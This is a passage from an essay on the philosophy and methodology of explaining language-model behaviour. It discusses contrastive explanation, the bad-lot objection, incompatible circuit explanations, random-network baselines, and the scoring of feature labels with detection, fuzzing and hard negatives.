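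An account can therefore be worth investigating without being a good explanation, just as a tip from an unreliable witness can be worth following up before anyone knows whether it is true.

### Explanations at different levels

Suppose a chess program moves its queen. One explanation is that it was saving the queen from capture, and another lists the arithmetic that produced the move. Both can be correct, so a rule that good explanations exclude alternatives might seem to force an unnecessary choice between them.

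List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends explanations of AI systems in terms of goals and choices. He draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining what a system does by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. List argues that a system's mechanical make-up does not by itself show that it isn't an agent, because people are also made of mindless parts.

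The conflict disappears once it is clear that a good explanation must exclude possible behaviours. The explanation that the program was saving its queen excludes many. It implies that the program would probably have left the queen where it was without the attacking piece, and would have looked for another way out if something had blocked the escape square. Dennett's own test for agency also depends on prediction. As List quotes it, the test is whether the system is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. The arithmetic can be used to answer different questions, such as whether the program would still have moved the queen if one of its stored numbers had been slightly larger. Both explanations can therefore be right, in different respects.

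Explanations at different levels can still conflict, so assigning two explanations to different levels does not prove that they are compatible. If the arithmetic showed that the program moves its queen every tenth turn regardless of the position, the claim that it moved the queen to save it would be false.

### Events that were unlikely to happen

Hempel thought that a statistical explanation must make the event highly probable. Salmon and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, gives an example of the kind they used. Two parents each carry one copy of gene variant A and one of variant B, and their child inherits two copies of A. The parents' genes explain this outcome, although its probability was only 0.25.

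Salmon's own example is harder to accept. A player tosses two bent pennies equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the overall probability of heads is 0.5. Suppose a toss comes up heads, and we learn that the player used the penny biased towards tails. This lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon argues that it explains the result. Improbable things happen, he writes, and making them look probable does not explain them. If the player adds a fair third penny and it lands heads, learning which penny it was leaves the probability at 0.5, and Salmon thinks this also explains the toss. For him, explaining an event means identifying the factors relevant to it, whether they raise its probability, lower it or leave it the same.

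This seems to count against the second premise, because the penny biased towards tails could have explained tails just as well as heads. Papineau (1985) shows why such flexibility is worrying. Suppose a drug usually works, but 90% of old people who take it do not recover. If an old patient recovers, someone can explain this by citing the drug, and if the patient does not, they can cite the drug together with the patient's age. People can explain language models in the same way. If a model answers a question about chemistry, they can cite its training to be helpful, and if it refuses, they can cite its training to avoid harm.

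Papineau's remedy is to require the explanation to mention every relevant feature. The explanation must then give the old patient a 10% chance of recovery whatever happens, so people cannot choose the feature to suit the outcome. Salmon points out that Hempel's version of this requirement would need an amendment to exclude the spell on the salt, so the remedy is incomplete.

An explanation that follows this rule can give an event a low probability and still rule out a lot. The penny biased towards tails would land heads ten times in a row about once in ten billion attempts, whereas the other penny would do so about 35% of the time. Woodward would say that the bias explains why the probability of heads is 0.1, but that the probability doesn't explain why this toss came up heads. Sober, whose position is between Woodward's and Salmon's, thinks that a cause explains why one thing happened rather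 than another only if it made the first more probable than the second. So a bias towards tails cannot explain why the penny landed heads rather than tails.

Woodward agrees that some improbable events have explanations. In the version of the paresis example he discusses, only about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, but nobody develops it without syphilis. Jones's syphilis explains his paresis because he would not have developed it otherwise. The explanation does not settle whether someone with syphilis will develop paresis, but it rules out paresis in anyone without syphilis.

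### Choosing the contrast class

Sober discusses an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and the rest are red. Someone draws a ball at random and it is green. Sober agrees with Salmon that the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green, but not why it was green rather than red. They do explain why it was green rather than purple, since the urn contained no purple balls. He suggests measuring how well an explanation answers a contrastive question by taking the probability it gives to what happened and subtracting the probability it gives to the alternative. The result is 0.2 for green rather than purple and −0.6 for green rather than red.

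The same true explanation can therefore pass or fail depending on the contrast class, so it is easy to make a poor explanation look good. "The prompt was in English" may rule out an answer in Finnish or Welsh, but it doesn't help someone who asked why the answer was wrong. Counting the excluded outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because anyone can keep adding outcomes that the explanation makes impossible. Sober therefore compares two theories only over the same finite set of outcomes, and adds outcomes to the set only when there is a reason to.

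Whether an explanation is good depends on the question, but the judgement is not arbitrary. If someone asks why the ball was green rather than red, the contents of the urn are a bad answer, even if they might explain why it was green rather than purple. The person who needs the answer should therefore choose the contrast class before seeing the explanation.

### The best of a bad lot

Choosing which rival explanations to consider raises a more serious problem. Many philosophers have defended inference to the best explanation, the rule that people should believe whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen objects that people can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". To believe the best of these hypotheses, they must already think that the true one is probably among them.

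He illustrates this with a horse race. Suppose the winner will probably be one of the first six horses, and the first horse is the best of the six. With illustrative numbers, the six might have a 60% chance between them, of which the first horse has 20% and the others 8% each. The first horse is easily the best of the six, but it will probably lose. In general,

$$P(\text{best is true}) = P(\text{truth is in the lot}) \times P(\text{best is true} \mid \text{truth is in the lot})$$

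Tests that only compare the candidates with one another can bring the last term close to 1, but they give no reason to think that the true explanation is among them.

The guessing experiment shows how this could happen with a language model. In four of its ten attempts to explain the answers in Russian, Claude Opus 4.5 did not include the cause in its first three guesses. An investigator who tested only those guesses might have found that one clearly outperformed the others, but it would still have been wrong. Generating hypotheses therefore matters more than one might conclude from Karvonen and colleagues' argument, because a test can only select among explanations that someone has proposed.

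Van Fraassen considers several replies. One is that people have a natural gift for thinking of the right range of hypotheses. He answers that evolution favoured traits that helped in the past, which is no reason to trust new theories. Another is that scientists must choose some theory to work with. He answers that a forced choice is little evidence of belief, since a hiker who will almost certainly freeze unless she jumps a crevasse may sensibly jump without expecting to get across.

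In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén divides the later replies into those that reformulate the rule and those that reject the objection as fallacious, incoherent or misguided. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, reformulates the rule so that people may apply it only once they have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which usually means late in an inquiry. This advice suits language models well, because guesses are easy to generate. If 100 guesses nearly always include something close to the cause, collecting 100 gives an investigator a reason to trust the lot that collecting three would not.

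Iranzo (2001) argues in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations* that the justification for believing an explanation does not depend on comparing it with rivals. Woodward's account of evidence makes this hard to accept. General relativity explains why dropped objects fall, but physicists do not treat falling objects as evidence for it, because Newton's theory also implies that they fall. The bending of starlight is evidence for general relativity because the rival theories do not predict the same result.

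Van Fraassen's objection shows that an explanation can beat its known rivals and still be false. It doesn't show that explanations needn't exclude any behaviour, and excluding behaviour gives some protection against a bad lot. Suppose the only explanation anyone had proposed for the Russian answer was that the word "vodka" triggered it. The champagne experiment would have counted heavily against this even if nobody had thought of the training data. It could not have counted against the explanation that the model sometimes changes language, or any other explanation that excludes nothing. The protection is incomplete, because a false explanation may make correct predictions in every case that anyone tests.

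### Two causes that are each enough

Some behaviour has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question and two hints that the answer is B: a Stanford professor thinks so, and so does the user. The model might respond as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

| Professor's hint | User's hint | Model answers B |
|---|---|---|
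| Present | Present | 95% |
| Removed | Present | 95% |
| Present | Removed | 95% |
| Removed | Removed | 20% |

Removing either hint alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the rate by 75 percentage points, so either hint is enough to produce the answer. In contrast, Gemma's mistake about randomNum largely depended on having both parameter names.

Methods that change one thing at a time will miss such causes. In preparing test questions, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by at most 15. By this standard, neither hint changes the behaviour. That is correct for each edit on its own, but it would be wrong to conclude that the hints played no part. The researchers also discard edits that change several things at once, since these usually make it harder to identify a cause.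 In this example, that filter could remove the only edit that reveals the cause.

Overdetermination therefore seems to allow a correct explanation to fit two cases equally well. The professor's hint was enough to make the model answer B, but the model answers B just as often without it. Some accounts of explanation avoid this problem by restricting their scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* describes one that applies only when there is a single causal path and no back-up cause is operating.

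Woodward considers a related case and accepts that there may be no answer. In this case, Jones has another condition that alone gives him a 10% chance of paresis, and syphilis raises the chance to 35%. Woodward says that if Jones develops paresis, nobody can conclude that syphilis caused it. Among 100 such patients, about 35 would develop paresis. If syphilis never prevents paresis, about 10 of those 35 would have developed it anyway, but we can't tell from these probabilities which 10.

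The two hints are easier to handle, because a researcher can rerun the same model with any combination of them. Without the user's hint, the professor's hint raises the rate from 20% to 95%. The explanation that either hint is enough fits all four rows of the table and rules out a rate of 95% in the last row. So the second premise still holds if the other cases include some in which the back-up cause is also missing.

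The number of combinations to test grows quickly. A prompt with ten suspicious phrases has 45 pairs to remove and 1,023 possible removals in all. A method that takes only 21 edits is to remove each phrase separately, then remove all ten and restore each one on its own. The separate removals find causes that are necessary for the behaviour, like Gemma's two parameter names, and the restorations find causes that are enough alone. This method could still miss more complicated combinations. Even the full table would not show whether the model uses both hints or relies on whichever it reads first and ignores the other. Both would produce the same four rates, so telling them apart would take evidence from inside the model.

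### The version that survives

The objections leave a more careful form of the criterion standing. Let *H* be an explanation of behaviour *B* in case *x*, and let *C* be a contrast class of other cases, chosen before anyone tests *H*. Then *H* is a good explanation only if there is a case *x′* in *C*, differing from *x* only in things that *H* cites, for which

$$\left| P(B \mid x, H) - P(B \mid x', H) \right| \geq \delta$$

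and the system really does behave differently in the two cases, in the way that *H* implies. Here *δ* is the smallest difference that matters for the purpose at hand.

The spell on the salt fails this condition, because the salt dissolves with or without it. The penny biased towards tails, although it made heads unlikely, passes with a difference of 0.8 if the contrast class includes the other bent penny. The explanation that either hint is enough passes with a difference of 0.75, but only if the contrast class includes the prompt with neither hint. "Because of its training data" fails until someone specifies which data and what the model would have done without them. The bold explanation of the sine waves fails because it implies that a sine wave would appear if a request for R code changed from writing new code to converting existing code, and no sine wave appears in R. The condition is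 necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, because a false explanation can pass if every difference it implies in the contrast class is real.

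## When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

Two contradictory explanations of the same behaviour can both make predictions that come true, in which case the evidence does not single out either one. The renaming experiment, for example, could not show whether Gemma was drawing on similar functions from its training data or relying on the ordinary meaning of "max".

Statisticians have a word for the missing property. If measurements reveal only the sum of two numbers, no amount of measuring will show what each number is, so the numbers are not "identifiable". An explanation is identifiable if, under fixed standards of validity, it is the only one that passes. Suppose *E* is the set of explanations under consideration and *T* is the set of tests. The survivors are

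$$S(T) = \{\, e \in E : e \text{ passes every test in } T \,\}$$

and identifiability means that *S(T)* has exactly one member. Adding tests can only shrink this set, and adding candidates can only enlarge it. A single survivor could still be false, since it may be the best of a bad lot.

Several explanations can pass the same tests without causing a problem if they are compatible, like the two accounts of why the chess program moved its queen. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

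### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues investigated whether only one explanation of a network can meet the standards of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field study a network's internal computation to recover the algorithm it runs, as Anthropic's researchers did for how Claude adds numbers. The team chose a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

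Their first search began by looking for where in the network the algorithm could be. A circuit is a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, working layer by layer from the inputs. A reading of a circuit was valid if every neuron's activity always matched its gate's output, given the readings of the neurons before it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

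A second network in the same paper has a neuron that can be read in two ways. Its activity was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one input was 1, and lowest when both were 1. The neuron computes NAND (on unless both inputs are 1) if the middle level counts as "on", and NOR (on only when both inputs are 0) if it counts as "off". Both readings give a consistent account of how the circuit computes XOR. Some of this ambiguity comes from the search, which allowed only two-valued gates. That excluded the description "the neuron becomes less active as more inputs are 1", which would cover both readings.

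The other search started with the algorithm. The researchers took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that carried out each step. They tested these neurons causally by copying their activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons. Together, the two searches produced 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible.

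Some differences between such explanations are trivial. In the second network, one algorithm assigns OR and NAND to a pair of neurons and another assigns NOR and AND to the same pair, which only swaps the meanings of 1 and 0. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable that does not affect the output also creates a new, equally faithful circuit. But some explanations differ more substantially, because they place the same step in different neurons.

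The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the count, but only up to four gates. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one either, and the researchers doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a candidate.

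These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but there are theoretical reasons to expect the same problem there. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that a single task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. This is because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that different sets of connections inevitably add up to almost the same result.

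Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz asked them who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in each model for this question and overwrote their activity with the values they had when the model was asked who the main character is. All three models then preferred "Simba". Yavuz did the same for other two-step questions, selecting 12 neurons separately for each, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group on its own question. Overwriting the whole group changed the answer to 10 questions in one model, 10 in another and 8 in the third. For 3, 7 and 7 of these questions respectively, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. So finding neurons that change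 the answer when overwritten does not show that they are the only ones that could do so.

### Random networks as a rival

Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This raises the worry that a method might find an explanation even when there is nothing to explain.

Neuroscientists have had this problem too. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some succeeded by chance.

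*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has its own dead salmons, including heat-maps that still look sensible after someone randomises the network. Its main demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. Some of this network's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe, a simple classifier used to predict a property from activations, also had some success. A standard statistical correction would remove the weak correlations. The harder cases are results that easily beat guessing but do not beat a random network.

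The proposed remedy is to run the same method on *B* randomised copies of the network and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

This test changed the conclusion about film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The test measures what training the later layers added, so a layer that fails may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the start and survives a pass through random layers.

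Doing better than a random network rules out only one alternative explanation, however. In another experiment, Yavuz gave a small model questions about capital cities with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. Switching off 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This comparison ruled out the idea that any 12 neurons would do, but it didn't show that the selected neurons help the model recall the capital. When Yavuz replaced their activity with the values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed whatever the question, so there was no evidence of anything specific to Paris.

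Larger components can have the same fault. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as entire blocks of neurons, are similar across examples of one task but also overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Such a circuit may be essential and still explain little about how the model does a particular task.

### Storytellers as a rival

When an explanation is in words, a more worrying rival is a system that tells plausible stories. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) considers language models that predict what people will choose and then give reasons for the choice. A model might predict accurately by exploiting patterns in past choices and then attach a plausible reason, which Wang describes as a predictor followed by a narrator. Other weak rivals write reasons after being told the choice, repeat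 textbook psychology, or produce whatever a judge will find most plausible. If any of these rivals could pass the same evaluation, passing it does not show that the model explains anything.

Suppose a model based on the idea that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains correctly predicts which gambles they will accept. The predictions do not establish that idea, because a general dislike of risk could lead to many of the same choices. To tell the two explanations apart, Wang suggests changing what counts as a loss, or choosing pairs of gambles for which they predict different choices. A study should also state exactly what its explanation is about, use evidence suited to that target, and limit its conclusion to the tasks and people it tested. It only has to rule out the rival explanations that its own design makes plausible.

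Wang writes about explanations of human decisions and treats whether a model's words match its own computation as a separate question. Applying the standard to AI behaviour therefore goes beyond Wang's argument, but the same reasoning holds. Claude said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Another model that saw only the problem and the answer would probably have said the same, so Claude's words are poor evidence of how it did the addition. A self-report would be better evidence if it correctly described something an outsider could not have guessed from the problem and the answer. The standard may also be easier to meet for AI systems than for people, because researchers can rerun the same system and look inside it.

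### Seven defensible choices

Incompatible explanations can also arise because competent analysts make different choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale wanted to know whether two analysts studying the same system with the same tool would file the same account.

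Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices: the method for finding a circuit, the way of switching off parts of the network, the altered text used for comparison, the score, the threshold that set the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the processing happened and how widely it was spread.

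Two of these analyses, picked at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the analyses) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next (28.5%) to a few components, mainly in late layers. Making the analyses more alike reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
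|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Only those using the same score | 59.4% |
| All, but the statement mentions only the layers | 57.3% |
| Only circuits of the same size, and only the layers | 27.1% |

Much of the disagreement therefore came from the size of the circuits. An analyst who keeps ten connections will describe the network differently from one who keeps 10,000. For random circuits, the figure in the last row would be 38.2%, so the real circuits contain some information about where the processing happens.

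The headline figure includes circuits that hardly reproduce the behaviour. Accuracy on the task ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and requiring a minimum accuracy would have excluded some of the rivals. Some of the agreement is also uninformative. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to one statement, but random circuits of that size also all led to a single statement, because they touch every component. The study covers one model and one task, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

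### When uniqueness is too much to ask

Perhaps nobody needs a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and accept that someone who wants explanations only for prediction or control could tolerate several.

This reply succeeds if all the surviving explanations give the same answer to every question people will use them to answer. Agreement on the tests is not enough, because people may later ask about cases the tests did not cover.

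In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the reply seems to work. They studied how five language models copy sequences, such as predicting "D" after seeing "A B C D" and then "A B C". They extracted 75 circuits using common, rare and mixed tokens. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, as if the models copied rare tokens by a different mechanism. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between groups made no reliable difference.

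Such a result could mean that the tests were too weak to find a difference. To check, the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. The procedure could still have missed an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points in accuracy. Someone who wants to know roughly how these models copy rare tokens can therefore use any of the circuits.

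Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Two circuits agreed on which examples they got right barely more often than chance would predict, given their accuracy. The most accurate ones still gave matching results on about 92% of examples, because they seldom made mistakes. They might be equally useful for predicting a typical answer, but not for predicting which prompts will cause an error. The reply also doesn't help settle whether the processing happens in early or late layers, because the analyses disagree about that.

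Some researchers would reject the reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network contains a unique "ur-explanation", consisting of the computations it actually performs. A faithful explanation, in their sense, must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. If they are right, at most one of two incompatible explanations is fully faithful, even if both predict every output. But as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* observes, someone who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that identifies it.

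The same paper gives an example of how the reply can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. One explanation is that A carries the signal, another is that B does, and a third is that both do. Suppose the only test is to keep the components named in an explanation and set the others to 0. All three explanations pass, and a preference for simplicity rules out the third but can't decide between the first two. Anyone who only wants to predict the output can use whichever they like.

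If an engineer wants to stop the system from responding to its input and believes that only A carries the signal, she will disable A, and the system will carry on as before because B still works. She could have caught the mistake by forcing each component to 1 in turn when the input is 0. The output becomes 1 both times, so forcing A refutes the explanation that only B matters, and forcing B refutes the explanation that only A matters. In a large network, researchers may not know which test would separate the rival explanations. The paper recommends that they then report all the explanations that remain, so that the engineer would at least know that disabling A might not be enough.

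## Labels for features inside a model

Rival labels for the same feature can also pass the same tests. The research group EleutherAI gives an example in which a feature is active on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The labels "idioms", "informal English" and "phrases containing the word 'the'" all fit these examples, but they lead to different predictions for other text. The feature should be active on "behind the sofa" if it responds to any phrase containing "the", but not if it responds only to idioms.

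A label can be too broad, so that some inputs fit it without activating the feature, or too narrow, so that the feature activates on inputs that don't fit it. A good label therefore has to exclude the inputs that don't activate the feature as well as cover those that do, but many of the usual ways of writing and scoring labels test only coverage.

### From examples to a label

The language model that writes a label from activating passages is called the explainer. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) searched 10 million tokens of text for such passages. They gave the explainer 32-token passages with the active tokens marked and the activation strengths listed at the end of each passage.

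The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that the passages with the strongest activations often lead to concise, specific labels that miss the feature's weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activations lead to labels that cover more but can be too broad to be meaningful.

In either case, the explainer sees almost only passages in which the feature is active. These passages do not discriminate between a label and a broader one that includes it. For example, every informal idiom fits both "idioms" and "informal English". To tell the two labels apart, the explainer would need to see an informal phrase that is not an idiom and learn whether the feature was active on it.

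### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Once researchers have a label, they usually score it by having another model use it. In simulation, a test OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for neuron labels, a model called the simulator predicts a feature's activity from its label. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Simulation is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. EleutherAI estimated that, at July 2024 prices, simulation with a cheap model would cost $4,700 per million features, compared with $125 for either of two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing.

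In detection, the scoring model reads the label and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues illustrate this with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The scorer should accept a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. It does not have to identify which word activates the feature.

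Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the individual words that activate a feature. Every passage activates the feature, but some have the active tokens marked and others have randomly chosen inactive tokens marked. The scorer uses the label to decide which passages are marked correctly. In the football example, it should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject one on "about" in a passage on offensive line coaches. It should also accept a mark on "running backs", where the feature is active, but a strict reader would reject that mark because a running back is not a tight end. Even this illustrative label is therefore slightly too narrow.

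Using both tests can help locate a fault in a label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose *DECODE* system helps people check automated labels, note that a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label captures the general context but misses the specific tokens. For example, the label "spelling and writing" might be enough for a scorer to recognise passages containing "freind" and "recieve", but it would not direct the scorer to the misspelled words.

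Very vague labels get low scores. One label that Paulo and colleagues display begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers nearly every noun. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing would score about 0.5. A more specific label, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", scored 0.95 and 0.88. Smaller mistakes are harder to catch. When EleutherAI inspected its fuzzing results, it found that the scorer had failed to identify the wrongly marked passages. Scorers may also get some items right without using the label.

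### The "pet" neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a simple example to show how a score can miss a bad label. A neuron in an image model is active only on pets. The researchers test it on six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

Let *A* be the set of inputs on which the neuron is active and *L* the set of inputs that fit the label. Three common measures are

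$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|}$$

where the bars mean the number of inputs in a set. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) takes all the inputs that are in either set and gives the share that are in both.

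| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than every other label. Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score because all three activating pictures show animals. Precision gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" the same perfect score because every picture of a dog or cat activates the neuron.

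A common way to check labels is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. Labels as broad as "animal" or "thing" would therefore pass, even for a neuron that responds only to certain animals.

### Two tests for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of whether a score discriminates between a correct label and a worse one. Both tests start with a list of the inputs that fit the correct label, then change the list in a way that should lower the score. The missing-labels test removes about half of the inputs at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test about doubles the list by adding random inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad.

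They applied the tests to 18 scores, using real neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A drop counted if it was larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to drop for more than 90% of the neurons, real and simulated, in both tests. The table gives the results on real neurons for six of the scores.

| Score | Neurons with a drop, missing labels | Neurons with a drop, extra labels | Passes both tests |
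|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Correlation, half the inputs strongly activating | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, inputs sampled evenly | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Only five of the 18 passed. Besides correlation and IoU, these were the F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), cosine similarity (which measures the angle between the activations and the label's list, treated as two arrows), and the area under the precision–recall curve (which summarises how precision changes with recall as the threshold varies).

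The two rows for correlation matter for simulation because researchers, to save money, have usually scored simulations on a mixture of the most strongly activating passages and random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this by taking half of their sample from the top 0.2% of activations, and correlation then failed. Having so many activating inputs in the sample makes the score behave like recall, so the fault is in the sampling and not in the idea of simulating a feature.

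Real mistakes in labels are not random, so the results of these tests may not apply to them. The researchers repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories, such as "animal" in place of "dog", and got essentially the same results. They also compared the scores on neurons whose function was already known, such as those in a model's final layer that each stand for one class. Correlation was the best at ranking right labels above wrong ones, with 0.88 out of a possible 1, but it reached only 0.66 with the mixed sample. Passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

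### Rare features and hard negatives

Most scores that failed did so because they work badly for rare features, which sparse autoencoders are designed to produce. One example is balanced accuracy, which researchers commonly use to report detection and fuzzing results. It averages the share of active inputs that fit the label and the share of inactive inputs that don't.

Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000. Its label fits all of those tokens and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. A million tokens would divide as follows.

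| | Fits the label | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 100 | 0 |
| Feature inactive | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The label correctly classifies all of the active tokens and 99.9% of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 99.95%. But it fits about 1,100 tokens, and only 100 of them activate the feature, so its precision is about 9%.

In general, if the feature is active on a share *π* of tokens and the label fits a share *r* of the active tokens and a share *f* of the inactive ones, then

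$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When *π* is tiny, the label is precise only if *f* is far smaller still. A test with random inactive tokens can hardly measure such a small *f*. If a researcher draws 20 such tokens, there is a 98% chance that none fits the label, in which case the label will look perfect.

The remedy is to test the label on hard negatives, inputs that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. If half of the inactive tokens in the test came from the 1,000 that fit the label, the label's balanced accuracy would fall from 99.95% to about 75%.

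In OpenAI's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, one feature was active on "stop" at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" got a high simulation score. EleutherAI explains that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. Random text would rarely expose the mistake, because few random passages contain "stop". Phrases such as "the bus stop" and "please stop here" would expose it, because they discriminate between the labels "stop" and "stop after a negative". Only the first label implies that the feature is active on them.

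Hard negatives can change what researchers believe about a whole class of features. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that seemed to respond to reasoning. They inserted tokens associated with a feature into other text and used a language model to look for counterexamples. The features were also active on text that had the style of reasoning but contained no reasoning, and the researchers found no feature that responded to reasoning itself. Ordinary examples could not have revealed this, because the style and the reasoning occur together in them.

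Researchers have several ways to find hard negatives. EleutherAI tried passages that activate features similar to the one under test. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for inactive sentences close to the activating ones. They report that these sentences refute labels more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. But random negatives remain in use. Kim and colleagues' system computes its detection scores with them and relies on people to notice what the scores miss.

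A score based on hard negatives does not estimate precision, however. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000, and its label fits all of those tokens but also wrongly fits 1 token in 10 million. The label's precision is 99.9%, but a tester who collected enough of those rare mistakes could give it a very low score. Hard negatives are useful for choosing between two labels, but to find out how often a label will mislead someone in practice, researchers also need to know how common the hard cases are.

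### Contrast while writing the label

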